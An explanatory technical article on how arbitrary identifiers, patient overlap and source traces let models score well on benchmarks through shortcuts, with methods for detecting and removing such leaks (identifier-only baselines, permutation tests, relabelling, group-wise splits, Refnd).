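An object's appearance can also identify it. In the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and swaps the cups, and the viewer has to say where the ball ends up. If the cups are identical, the viewer must follow the right one through every swap, but if the ball starts under the only red cup, the viewer can just look for that cup at the end.

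Colour is an arbitrary identifier here, because painting the cups would not change where the ball is. It also needn't predict the answer across videos. The ball could be under the red cup in one video and the blue cup in the next, so a check for correlations between colours and answers would find nothing. Colour helps a model only because it stays the same within each video. Object tokens in 3D scenes give a model a way to name its answer, but a distinctive cup lets it answer without the skill that the shell game is supposed to test.

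In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) looked for this shortcut in the Perception Test, a video benchmark whose 3,525 test videos include 189 of cup games. Some clips had distinctive cups, others had transparent cups that showed the ball, and a few ended with someone lifting the cups.

After the researchers removed clips with such clues, 107 questions remained. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the full dataset but 36.45% on these questions. On the 65 videos with exactly three cups and at least one swap, it scored 30.77%, close to the one-third expected from guessing. The other four models tested on these videos scored between 34% and 42%, which is also consistent with guessing on so few videos.

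The fall from 80% probably overstates the effect of the clues. If each clip has one question, Gemini could have scored at most 64% on the 189 cup games, even if it answered every removed clip correctly. In that case, the 80% must include other, easier kinds of video. The near-chance score on identical cups is stronger evidence that the model could not track them.

Liu and Lee confirmed this with VET-Bench, a set of 100 computer-generated videos in which three identical cups or cards change places five times. Gemini 3 Pro scored 34%, and the other existing models they tested, 16 in all, also scored close to chance. Most models were almost perfect when nothing moved, but their accuracy dropped sharply after a single swap.

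The videos contained enough information to find the ball. Another model, Molmo2, scored above 90% after the researchers trained it to write down the target's position throughout the video before answering.

Identifiers provably make it easier to track objects through a series of swaps. If each object looks different, a model can search the frames for a match without working through the swaps in order. Assuming a widely held conjecture in complexity theory, a standard model of fixed depth cannot track five or more identical objects through arbitrarily many swaps without writing intermediate steps. The proof does not cover games with three cups, so it cannot by itself explain the failures on VET-Bench.

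## Detecting an identifier shortcut

An identifier shortcut requires both a leak in the data and a model that uses it. Charts and an identifier-only baseline can reveal the leak, while a relabelling test and retraining show whether a particular model uses it. The table lists these steps in order of increasing effort.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plot the answers | Identifiers and correct answers | Charts of the answers by identifier value, order and count |
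| 2. Train an identifier-only baseline | Identifiers in several encodings, and correct answers | A held-out score to compare with chance |
| 3. Relabel the test cases | A trained model, test cases and fresh identifiers | The share of outputs that change, and the change in score |
| 4. Retrain without identifiers | Training and test data with the identifiers removed | The difference between the old and new scores |

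### Plotting the answers

Charts used to detect an identifier shortcut should show how the share of each answer varies with the identifier's value, its rank in sorted order, and how often it occurs. They should cover only the training data, because suspicious ranges that a researcher picks by looking at the test answers will seem more predictive than they are.

Grouping identifiers by value can give a different picture from grouping them by order. In the KDD Cup data, about 36% of the patients numbered up to 20,000 had cancer, compared with 1% of those numbered from 100,000 to 500,000. A chart with bars 500,000 numbers wide would have combined them into a single bar at about 14%. Sorting the patients by number and dividing them into ten equal groups would have separated most of them. The chart by count, which groups identifiers by how often they appear, is for leaks like the one in the Quora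 question pairs, where the identifiers' values meant nothing.

A clear pattern shows that the identifiers are informative, and its shape often suggests why. Small bumps are weaker evidence. If the labels are assigned by fair coin toss and each of ten bars covers 100 cases, at least one bar will differ from 50% by more than ten percentage points in about 30% of datasets.

A flat bar chart rules out only patterns that its bars are narrow enough to show. If the diagnosis switched after every ten patients, bars covering 100 patients each would all be at 50%.

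### Training an identifier-only baseline

The baseline is a classifier that learns to predict the answers from the identifiers and nothing else. Any other input makes its score ambiguous. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, trained a program to guess the answers to medical questions about images from the answer options and identifiers for each question's source. On one of their six datasets it was right 57.78% of the time, compared with 20% for chance, but the score doesn't show how much of the gain came from the options and how much from the identifiers.

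A classifier can only find patterns that are visible in its inputs, so the researcher should present the identifiers in several ways. The table uses an invented patient identifier, B2-0412.

| Encoding | Value for B2-0412 | Pattern it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Raw number | 412 | Ranges and long runs of one answer |
| Prefix | B2 | Sites or sub-collections with different answers |
| Leading digits | 04 | Blocks of numbers issued to different sources |
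| Rank | 388th of 1,000 | Trends with order when the numbers have large gaps |
| Frequency | Occurs 3 times | Answers that depend on how often an object occurs |
| Nearest identifiers in the training data | 4 of the 5 nearest patients are sick | Short runs of one answer |

The last encoding uses labels, so it must take them only from training cases and never include a case's own label.

Detecting the shortcut also depends on the choice of classifier. Suppose a hospital numbers 1,000 patients from 1 to 1,000, and only patients 251 to 750 are sick. Logistic regression on the raw number can only model a risk that steadily rises or falls as the number increases. The average number is 500.5 for both sick and healthy patients, so neither direction helps, and the AUC is 0.5. A decision tree can split the numbers at 250 and 750, so it would classify nearly every held-out patient correctly.

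The tree would miss other patterns. If the hospital gave odd numbers to sick patients and even numbers to healthy ones, a tree would need a new split between almost every pair of neighbouring numbers, and what it learned about one number would not help with the next. An input containing only the last digit would expose the pattern. The list of encodings should therefore reflect the ways the identifiers might have been assigned. In the document benchmark, the accuracy of Larson and Leach's code-only classifier rose from 42.0% to 69.2% as they added encodings.

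If a baseline trained only on the identifiers clearly beats chance on held-out data, the identifiers predict the answer. Whether this counts as leakage depends on whether the link would exist in real use. If the baseline scores at chance, a different classifier or encoding might still reveal a link.

### Checking whether the score could be chance

A permutation test estimates how often a baseline would score as well as it did if the identifiers were unrelated to the answers. The researcher shuffles the answers among the cases to break any real link with the identifiers, then trains and scores the baseline again. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores that chance can produce.

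Suppose a baseline has an AUC of 0.58 on 300 test patients, half of them sick. The researcher repeats the shuffle 999 times, and in eight of these the AUC is 0.58 or higher. If *b* is the number of shuffles that match or beat the real score and *m* is the total number of shuffles, the p-value is

*p* = (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1) = (8 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.009.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why the formula adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator. If the identifiers and diagnoses are unrelated, the real data are in effect one more shuffle, so their AUC is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The probability of ninth place or better is therefore 9/1,000.

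Many programs instead report *b*/*m*, which can be exactly zero. This is a serious mistake when a researcher runs many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, none of which has an effect, with 1,000 shuffles for each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero and would still count as significant after any correction for the number of tests.

A small p-value rejects the hypothesis that the inputs and labels are independent (*Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests*, 2017), but it does not show that the dependence is large. The table gives the standard error of the AUC for an uninformative ranking when half of the test cases are positive.

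| Test cases | Standard error of the AUC |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.13 |
| 300 | 0.033 |
| 100,000 | 0.0018 |

An AUC of 0.60 is weak evidence of a leak with only 20 cases. With 100,000 cases, an AUC of 0.51 would be strong evidence, but the leak would be too weak to matter in most benchmarks. A report should therefore give both the AUC and the p-value.

Trying several encodings makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. If the baseline with the AUC of 0.58 was the best of six, the simplest correction is to multiply its p-value by six, which gives 0.054. This correction is stricter than necessary, because encodings such as the raw number and the rank tend to give similar results.

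A better method is to try all six encodings on every shuffled dataset and record the highest AUC each time. If the highest AUC reaches 0.58 in 36 of the 999 shuffles, the p-value is 37/1,000, or 0.037. This is still fairly good evidence of a leak, but much weaker than a p-value of 0.009 would be.

The comparison is fair only if the researcher repeats every step used on the real data for each shuffle. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) recommends retraining the classifier after each shuffle, because the test is meant to show whether any classifier could learn to beat chance. Shuffling only the test labels would check a single, already trained classifier.

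When patients have several records each, the shuffle should move all of a patient's labels together. Otherwise it also destroys the similarity between records of the same patient, and chance scores look lower than they should. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) shuffles labels by group in this way and points out that the p-value can't be smaller than 1 divided by the number of possible arrangements. If every patient in a hospital shares one label, and three of six hospitals are positive, there are only 20 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05 however many patients the hospitals have.

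### How the split affects the baseline

A baseline can also score well by recognising individual patients whose other records were in the training data. A group-wise split prevents this, but only if the researcher knows which records belong together. When Toufah and colleagues combined the two parts of CBIS-DDSM, a collection of film mammograms, and kept the official splits, they found 31 patients in both the training and test data. Neither part had any overlap by itself.

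A dataset can also identify its patients without patient numbers. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (2026) examines 29,083 chest X-rays, each with 11 values from the patient's health record. These values and the diagnoses are the same on all of a patient's X-rays, even those taken years apart. Only 152 of the 9,821 distinct sets of values belong to more than one patient. A model that memorises the sets can therefore recognise a patient and copy the diagnosis, unless the split keeps all of each patient's X-rays together.

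Splitting the data by patient still leaves neighbouring patient numbers on both sides of the split. Suppose the diagnosis switches after every ten patients. With a random split, the training patients whose numbers are closest to a test patient's usually have the same diagnosis, so a baseline that copies their diagnosis does well. If the researcher instead holds out whole blocks of 100 consecutive numbers, most test patients' numbers are far from any in the training data, and the same baseline falls to chance.

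The benchmark's own split shows whether the leak could have raised published scores, and the block split shows whether the pattern would extend to a new range of numbers. A benchmark that divides its data at random can still be affected by the leak even if the score on the block split is low.

### The 0.60 acceptance test

Toufah and colleagues turned the baseline into a rule for deciding whether to train on a dataset. Each of their checks trains a classifier on information that should be unrelated to the diagnosis. If any classifier has an AUC above 0.60, work on the dataset stops until someone has investigated it.

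The checks cover image dimensions, four measures of texture, the sub-collection a record came from, and the serial number in the patient identifier. Another check uses a patient characteristic such as age, but its result never stops the work, because age can be genuinely associated with cancer.

The classifier uses gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, with default settings. The researchers chose not to tune it so that nobody could accuse them of adjusting it until a dataset failed. Tuning might have uncovered more leakage, so they treat each result as a lower bound.

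They ran the checks on six public collections of mammograms. The table gives one result for each collection, including CMMD, the Chinese database.

| Collection | Information | AUC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAU-BCMD (public copy) | Image dimensions | 0.979 | Stop |
| CMMD (both parts) | Sub-collection | 0.775 | Stop |
| CBIS-DDSM (both parts) | Image dimensions | 0.654 | Stop |
| VinDr-Mammo (60% of the images) | Image dimensions | 0.573 | Pass |
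| M-SYNTH (simulated images) | Whole-image measurements | 0.507 | Pass |
| INbreast | Image dimensions | 0.486 | Pass |

The labels in KAU-BCMD are radiologists' ratings. No image they rated negative has the same dimensions as one they rated suspicious, so a program could separate the two groups almost perfectly from their dimensions alone.

Toufah and colleagues give three reasons for setting the AUC threshold at 0.60. First, the AUC expected by chance is 0.50, and repeated splits of the same data varied little around it. The largest standard deviation was 0.0217, so 0.60 is about 4.6 standard deviations above chance. Second, they calculate that, under a standard statistical model, an AUC of 0.60 corresponds to a difference of 0.36 standard deviations between the two groups, which is a small effect. Third, they recomputed the verdicts at other thresholds. Of 24 results, 14 failed at 0.60,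 compared with 16 at 0.55, 12 at 0.65, and 10 at both 0.70 and 0.75.

The first reason is weaker than it sounds because repeated splits reuse the same patients, so they don't measure how much the AUC would vary with a different sample of patients. In a small dataset, a check's AUC could exceed 0.60 by chance.

The threshold can also miss a leak that affects only some patients. Suppose a fifth of the sick patients have patient numbers in a range that contains no healthy patients, and the other patient numbers are random. A model could diagnose that fifth with certainty, but the AUC would be only 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60, which does not exceed the threshold. A chart of diagnoses by patient number would show the range.

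Toufah and colleagues describe the rule as a screen, not a statistical test. They report no p-values and make no correction for the number of checks, because a correction would let more faulty datasets through. This is reasonable if a false alarm leads only to an investigation, but it means that a failed check near the threshold doesn't prove a leak.

They wrote down the threshold and the checks of image dimensions, texture and age before running any of them on CMMD. They added the sub-collection check after the pooled data failed on texture. They added the serial-number check only after D1, the part of CMMD they then kept, had passed on dimensions and texture. The dimensions check could not have found a problem in CMMD, because all of its images are the same size.

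The researchers acknowledge that they added the serial-number check late, and conclude that passing is "not a certificate". If they had kept to the original list, they would have trained on a dataset whose serial numbers almost reveal the diagnosis. They also decided only after seeing the results to judge some collections by the average over 20 splits, which changed the verdict on both parts of CBIS-DDSM from pass to fail. Image dimensions gave AUCs of 0.5884 for masses and 0.5625 for calcifications on the official splits, but the averages were 0.6349 and 0.6876. The official calcification figure came from only 37 test images, so the average is probably the better estimate there.

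### The Test-set Stress-Test

Many benchmarks for language and vision models consist only of a test set, so they have no training data for a baseline. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that designers train a baseline on the test questions before releasing a benchmark.

The Test-set Stress-Test uses k-fold cross-validation. It divides the questions into *k* equal parts, usually five. With five parts, it trains a model on four and scores it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been held out once. Every question then has a score from a model that did not train on it. The model is given the questions and answer options but not the images or videos.

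Brown and colleagues define a question's bias score as the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For questions with a numerical answer, the score measures how close the model's answer is to the correct one. A high bias score suggests that the question can be answered without looking, so designers can use it to decide which questions to inspect, rewrite or remove. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions.

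The main version trains Qwen2-7B, a language model, and compares its scores before and after training. This separates what the model already knew from what it learned from patterns in the test set.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
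| MMStar (chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (questions requiring expert knowledge) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The gains come from unrounded scores, so some differ slightly from the other columns.

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use template-based questions whose answers follow simple patterns. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". Of the 64 CV-Bench questions about whether books or another object is closer, 60 have books as the answer.

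On MMMU, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, but training did not improve Qwen2-7B's score. GPT-4o's success therefore probably came mostly from prior knowledge. Testing a model without the images can also miss a leak if the model isn't trained first. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 on the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench, about the same as on MMStar, but training raised its score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and only 5.4 on MMStar.

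A second version of the test replaces the language model with a random forest and hand-made features, such as the type of question, the objects it mentions and the average answer for those objects. The forest trains in seconds and shows which features matter. It scored 43.0% on VSI-Bench, compared with 34.0% for giving the most frequent answer to each type of question, and 56.1% on CV-Bench, compared with 41.8% for guessing. For questions about object size, the average size of that kind of object in the training folds accounted for almost all of the feature importance. Dishwashers, for example, average 90.4 centimetres with a standard deviation of only 3.4.

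Features based on answers can leak the label, as in Sharma's experiment with random category codes. Brown and colleagues excluded any feature that used the held-out question's own answer. They suggest checking for leaks by shuffling the answers in the held-out fold, which should leave every feature value for that fold unchanged. The same check would work for the nearest-identifier encoding.

Questions about the same room can also fall into different folds. When the researchers put all of each room's questions in the same fold, the random forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, while the language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. Most of what the language model learned was therefore not specific to particular rooms.

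The results depend on the details of the method. On CV-Bench, the gain ranged from about 13 to 18 points across runs. On MMMU, it was −0.7 points when measured by the probability of the correct option, but 5.4 points when measured by accuracy. The bias scores of individual questions are even less reliable. The language model and the random forest each selected 200 questions to remove from VSI-Bench, and only about 19 questions were in both sets, although the two methods also ranked questions by slightly different scores.

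The test withholds only the images, so it detects any pattern in the text. None of the patterns described here involves arbitrary identifiers. A designer who suspects an identifier shortcut could use the same procedure with only the file names, object numbers or option letters as input.

The trained baseline also has an advantage over an ordinary model because it has seen the answers to four-fifths of the test. But training data from the same source as the test often contains the same patterns. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 without them, so most of the apparent progress did not require the videos.

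### Relabelling the test cases

A strong baseline that uses only identifiers does not show that another model uses them too. Even if a patient number predicts the diagnosis perfectly, the other model may not use it, or may never have had it as an input.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish between a cue being present and a model depending on it. They edited 200 medical images to remove arrows, circles and other marks that hinted at the answer. Some models had often mentioned the marks in their explanations but lost little accuracy without them. A model's written reasoning is therefore weak evidence of which cues it depends on.

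Editing a question to remove a clue can also change its difficulty. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues revised 306 questions whose correct option was conspicuously long, and average accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points. The models chose the edited wrong options more often than before and the other wrong options less often. The missing clue may explain much of the drop, but the edits may also have made some options more plausible.

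Replacing arbitrary identifiers leaves the task unchanged, which makes a cleaner experiment possible. In a relabelling test, the researcher gives the test cases new identifiers, runs the trained model again and compares its outputs with the original ones. The new identifiers should have the same format and range as the old ones, since an unfamiliar format might itself change the outputs. Shuffling the existing identifiers among the patients is an easy way to ensure this.

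Each object must keep one new identifier wherever it appears. If the model answers with an identifier, the researcher must translate it back to the original before comparing answers. Some models give different answers to the same input, so the researcher should run the original test twice to measure that variation and average the relabelled results over several sets of new identifiers.

Suppose a model diagnoses 900 of 1,000 test patients correctly and always gives the same answer to the same input. After a researcher shuffles the patients' ID numbers, 180 diagnoses change. Of these, 130 go from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls from 90% to 82%.

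The 180 changed answers show that the model depends on the numbers, and the imbalance between 130 and 50 shows that the original numbers were helping it. If the original numbers had been random, another random set would have done equally well on average, and the two kinds of change would have been about equally common. A model that had memorised useless numbers could also change many answers, but its accuracy would not consistently fall.

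The fall of eight points measures the model's reliance on the numbers, not score inflation, because the shuffled numbers can actively mislead it.

If no outputs change, the model is probably not using the identifiers' values on these cases. It could still be using something that the relabelling did not change, such as how often each identifier occurs, codes printed on the images or differences between the machines that took them.

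### Retraining without the identifiers

Finally, the researcher measures how much the identifiers affect the benchmark score by removing them from the training and test data, training a new model of the same kind and comparing its score with the original model's. If the task needs identifiers, as some graph problems do, the researcher can instead give every example fresh random ones.

Everything else should stay the same, including the split and the training settings. The choice of final model matters too, because developers often save several versions during training and keep the one that does best on a validation set. Larson and Leach removed the codes from both the training and validation pages. Otherwise they might have selected a version for how well it coped with codes it had not learned to use.

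Training involves randomness, so a single run of each model is not enough. Suppose three runs with identifiers average 90.0% and three runs without them average 89.4%, and scores typically vary by half a point from run to run. The standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points, so the gap of 0.6 points could easily be due to chance.

A clear fall in the score shows that the identifiers raised it. If the score does not fall, the original model may still rely on the identifiers, and only the relabelling test can detect this.

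A model retrained without the identifiers could keep its score by using the same leak, because the remaining inputs may also contain it, as the image features in the KDD Cup data partly did. A stable score therefore doesn't rule out the leak by itself. The researcher can check for this by training a classifier to predict the identifier's prefix or range from the remaining inputs.

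## Removing the shortcut, and why deleting the identifier can fail

Deleting an identifier removes the shortcut only if the model was using its value and no other part of the data carries the same information. Other problems need different fixes, and any fix can fail.

| Fault | Remedy | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model can read an informative value | Delete or mask the identifier | The other inputs reveal the same group, as the image features did in KDD Cup 2008 |
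| Values or their order predict the answer | Draw fresh random identifiers | Each object's identifier still occurs as often as before, so counts leak as they did in the Quora data |
| A program draws identifiers differently for right and wrong answers | Correct the program and generate the data again | The answer may now share its identifier with a wrong option, which makes the question ambiguous |
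| The model recognises people or objects from its training data | Use a group-wise split | New patients from the same source still carry the source's clues |
| A pattern remains after the other steps | Rebalance or prune the data | The remaining cases no longer represent the task |

Correcting the program that generates the data removes the cause of the shortcut, so it is the best choice for generated benchmarks. It isn't an option for hospital records, which can't be regenerated. Pruning should come last because it throws data away.

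A remedy can also work only partly. Larson and Leach covered document codes with white boxes before retraining their models, but the boxes still showed where the codes had been. Redrawing node identifiers throughout training often failed to make graph networks ignore the identifiers' values.

### When the content reveals the person

Deleting patient numbers is least effective when each patient has several records, because the measurements can identify the patient just as well. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give an example with four people who each always walk at the same speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A rule that slow walkers have the disease is only 50% accurate, because it is right about the fastest and slowest people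 but wrong about the other two.

Suppose each person has ten records, and a researcher uses a record-wise split, which assigns records to training and test data at random, regardless of whom they belong to. When the model receives a test record with a speed of 0.4, the training data almost certainly contain other records with that speed, all from the same healthy person. The model can therefore reach 100% accuracy by matching each test record to the same person's training records, without learning anything that would help with a fifth person. Walking speed now identifies each person, as the patient number did before. A group-wise split prevents this shortcut.

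Real measurements can identify people very reliably. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, a study that tried to recognise autism from children's movements, also trained classifiers to tell which child had made each movement. With record-wise splits, the classifiers were right every time.

### Error rates with the two kinds of split

Saeb and colleagues compared the two splits on smartphone recordings of 30 people who sat, stood, lay down, walked, and went up and down stairs. Each of the 10,299 records contained 561 measurements from 2.56 seconds of activity, and they used a random forest to classify the activity.

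With a record-wise split, the error rate was about 2%, even with data from only two people. With a group-wise split, it was 27% when the forest was trained on one person and tested on the other. The group-wise error fell to 9% with 30 people divided into two halves, and to about 7% when the forest was trained on 29 people and tested on the remaining one.

Everyone in this dataset did all six activities, so recognising a person would not by itself reveal the activity. The forest probably benefited from training on examples of how each person walked or climbed stairs. The experiment therefore shows how much it can help to test a model on people from its training data, but it does not show the diagnostic shortcut in the walking example.

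For the shortcut itself, Saeb and colleagues simulated patients and healthy people. Each measurement was a sum of four parts:

measurement = *a* × disease + *b* × person + *c* × record + *d* × noise.

Disease is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people. The person term is a random number that stays the same in all of a person's records, and the record term changes from one record to the next. A large *b* means people differ greatly for reasons unrelated to the disease.

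When the simulated study had only four people, increasing *b* alone sharply raised the group-wise error but not the record-wise error, because the forest could identify each person from the training data. The researchers then generated ten new people to find the forest's true error. The group-wise estimate was close to it, while the record-wise estimate was far too low. The gap between the estimates shrank as the study grew to 32 people, who were harder to tell apart.

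Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict medical outcomes. Of these, 28 used record-wise splits. Among the 47 papers that reported a usable figure, the median error was 5.6% for record-wise splits and 13.0% for group-wise splits. The papers studied different conditions, so the split may not explain the whole difference. Readers do not seem to have penalised the record-wise papers, which had a median of 9.0 citations, compared with 10.5 for the others.

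*Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* (2026), a review of research on mental health around childbirth, describes two studies that still pooled everyone's daily records before splitting them at random. A third kept each participant's records together, and a fourth did not report how it split them.

### Shuffling the diagnoses person by person

A gap between the two error rates suggests that a model recognises people, but it does not show how much of the record-wise score comes from doing so. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, designed a permutation test to measure this:

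1. Split the records at random, so that people have records in both the training and the test data.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, giving all of a person's records the same new diagnosis.
3. Train a classifier on the new labels and measure its AUC on the test records, which also have the new labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and compare the results with 0.5 and with the AUC for the real diagnoses.

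Suppose four patients and four healthy people each have one recording in the training data and one in the test data. Shuffling the diagnoses between people might label one patient healthy in both recordings. Nothing about the disease supports that label, but a classifier that recognises the patient's voice will still predict it. An average AUC well above 0.5 on shuffled diagnoses therefore measures how well the classifier recognises people. If the real diagnoses do not give a clearly higher AUC, there is no evidence that the classifier has learned anything about the disease.

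Chaibub Neto's team applied the test to mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. They chose 11 men with the disease and 11 without it, matched by age, who had each contributed at least 100 records. A random forest using 13 voice measurements had an AUC of 0.952 with a record-wise split. With shuffled diagnoses, the median AUC was 0.954, and about 58% of 10,000 shuffles did at least as well as the real labels. The model's high score therefore came almost entirely from recognizing who was speaking.

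The results were different for a screen-tapping task. The forest again recognised people, but only 1.4% of shuffles matched its score on the real diagnoses, so it had also learned something about the disease. A high AUC on shuffled labels does not mean the data are useless.

The team published the test in 2019 in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, where they also applied it to two more collections of voice recordings, one from 32 people and one from 40. The AUCs for shuffled diagnoses were far above 0.5 in both. In the mPower data, the AUCs fell as the researchers included more people, but those for voice recordings remained very high even with 240 people.

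An AUC slightly above 0.5 needs careful interpretation. In one simulation, 13 patients differed from seven healthy people only because of the disease, yet the median AUC for shuffled diagnoses was 0.55. A random shuffle often gives the label "sick" to a larger share of one group than the other. Because the training and test data share the shuffled labels, a classifier can then use real signs of the disease to predict them.

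The test also requires each person to have a single label, so it would not work directly on Saeb and colleagues' activity data, where a person's label changes from one record to the next.

### The case against group-wise splits

Max Little, a reviewer of Saeb and colleagues' paper, argues in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) that group-wise splits can make a model look worse than it would be with more data. If people vary widely, holding out one person can remove an essential part of the pattern from the training data. The model then underfits, failing to learn a real relationship.

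Suppose a disease makes most patients hoarse but a few unusually quiet, and a study of 20 patients includes only one quiet patient. When the researcher holds out that patient, the model has no examples of quietness as a symptom. A study of 2,000 patients would include many quiet ones, so a model trained on it would have a lower error than the one measured in the small study.

As evidence that people can vary this much, Little points to a collection of Parkinson's voice data in which each person's distribution of one measurement differed significantly from the distribution for everyone else. He argues that underfitting could therefore explain the gap that Saeb and colleagues attribute to models recognising people.

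Underfitting cannot be the whole explanation in the mPower data. Shuffled diagnoses have no real relationship with the voice measurements, but the forest still predicted them with a median AUC of 0.954. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also found signs of underfitting in the tapping data with group-wise splits, but these largely disappeared when they used 290 people instead of 22. Saeb and colleagues' group-wise error on the activity data also fell as they added people.

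A group-wise score from a small study probably underestimates what a larger study could achieve, but it is still a better estimate than a record-wise score of how the existing model would perform on new patients. In their reply to Little, Saeb and colleagues point out that a record-wise split in a small study would let a model "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses.

Gaël Varoquaux, another reviewer, argues that a model's intended use should determine how the data is split. A model that follows a known patient should be trained on that patient's earlier records and tested on later ones. A model for use in new hospitals should be tested on data from hospitals it did not train on. He also recommends testing on 10% to 20% of the data rather than holding out one person or record at a time, because such small test sets give unreliable error estimates.

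Little's other objection is harder to answer. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can separate the groups by signs of age. A group-wise split will not reveal this, because it stops the model from benefiting from recognizing particular people but does not remove differences caused by how researchers recruited them.

### Brain scans without patient numbers

Deleting the patient numbers before release, perhaps to protect privacy, can make it harder to stop models from recognising patients. A model can still recognise a patient from the images, but without the numbers, other researchers can no longer keep all of that patient's images on the same side of the split between training and test data.

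Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, found this problem in widely used collections of brain-tumour MRI scans. The most popular, the Nickparvar corpus, has 5,600 training images and 1,600 test images but no patient identifiers. Its creator assembled it from three earlier collections, one of which had an anonymous patient key for each image.

To recover the keys, the researchers shrank every image to 64 by 64 grey pixels, adjusted for brightness and contrast, and counted two images as a match if their correlation was at least 0.98. A common alternative, comparing short codes calculated from each image, was useless here because scans of the same body part look so alike. It flagged 93% of the test images in a collection of chest X-rays that contained no copies.

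The team traced 201 of the 1,600 test images to the collection with patient keys. Of these, 192 (95.5%) came from patients who also had images in the training data. The rate may differ for the remaining test images, but a random split would produce a high rate. The original collection contains 3,064 images from only 233 patients, or about 13 each, so at least one of a patient's other images will nearly always end up in training.

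Separately, 460 test images (28.8%) were near-copies of training images. Vangala and colleagues trained nine kinds of neural network and scored them with and without these images. The table gives some of the results as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis.

| Network | All test images | Near-copies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Small hand-designed network | 58.9% | 62.2% |
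| ResNet-50 | 87.4% | 89.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Removing the near-copies raised the score by 0.9 points on average, so they had not inflated it. The networks may not have memorised individual images during their short training, or the copied images may have been harder than the rest, which would have hidden any benefit from memorising them. The researchers tried to check whether the copied images were harder by using two models that had not trained on these collections, but one did better on the copied images than on the rest and the other did worse.

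The experiment does not show whether the patient overlap inflated the scores. Removing the near-copies left other images of the same patients on both sides of the split, and the team did not score the networks on new patients only. The researchers did test the networks on 559 images from another collection, from which they had removed every image that also appeared in the Nickparvar corpus. Balanced accuracy was 3.0 points lower on average. This might suggest that any inflation was small, but some of that collection's labels are wrong, and most of its images have no patient keys either.

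Even with a perfect split by patient, a model could use an image's source as a shortcut. In the Nickparvar corpus, the images without tumours came from a different source than many of those with tumours. A classifier given only file properties, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings, separated the two groups with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%. The best network, which used the images, reached 98.9%.

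The networks did not receive the file properties, but they could have used other traces of the source, such as typical brightness or resizing method. Testing on new patients from the same sources would not rule this out, because their images would have the same traces. Holding out a whole source would test for it, unless that source supplied every example of one diagnosis, which would leave the networks no examples of that diagnosis to learn from.

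### Splitting data with hidden links

Some datasets never had a patient or group key. In protein datasets, for example, many proteins resemble one another because they descend from a common ancestor, and related proteins often behave alike. A protein's family therefore works like an unrecorded shared identifier.

Refnd, the splitting method from Lavertu and colleagues, is designed to recover such groups from the data. It links any two items whose difference is below a chosen threshold. Items connected directly or through a chain of links form a group, and each group goes entirely into either the training or the test data.

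If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three belong in the same group even if A and C have little in common, so a long enough chain could join most of the dataset into one group. Refnd can therefore divide large groups where they have few links. Some links then cross between the training and test data, so Refnd deletes every training item with a known link to a test item. To save time, it uses an approximate search instead of comparing every pair.

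Lavertu and colleagues tested the method on 11,059 peptides (short chains of amino acids). The task was to predict how strongly each one acts against the bacterium *E. coli*. They compared Refnd with a random split and with MMseqs2, an established program that groups similar sequences, and set the threshold for both programs at 50% sequence identity. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured strength, averaged over ten splits, with training sets of equal size.

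| Split | Linear model | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| MMseqs2 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Refnd | 0.516 | 0.505 |

The neural network's clear advantage over the linear model disappeared with Refnd. That advantage had probably come from recognising families. In one random split, the network's correlation was 0.729 for test peptides that were at least 80% identical to a training peptide, but 0.498 for those that were at most 50% identical to any training peptide.

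Refnd has its own drawbacks. The training, validation and test sets contained about 8,870 peptides on average, so roughly a fifth of the data was lost. The approximate search also missed a few links, which left some similar pairs in different sets.

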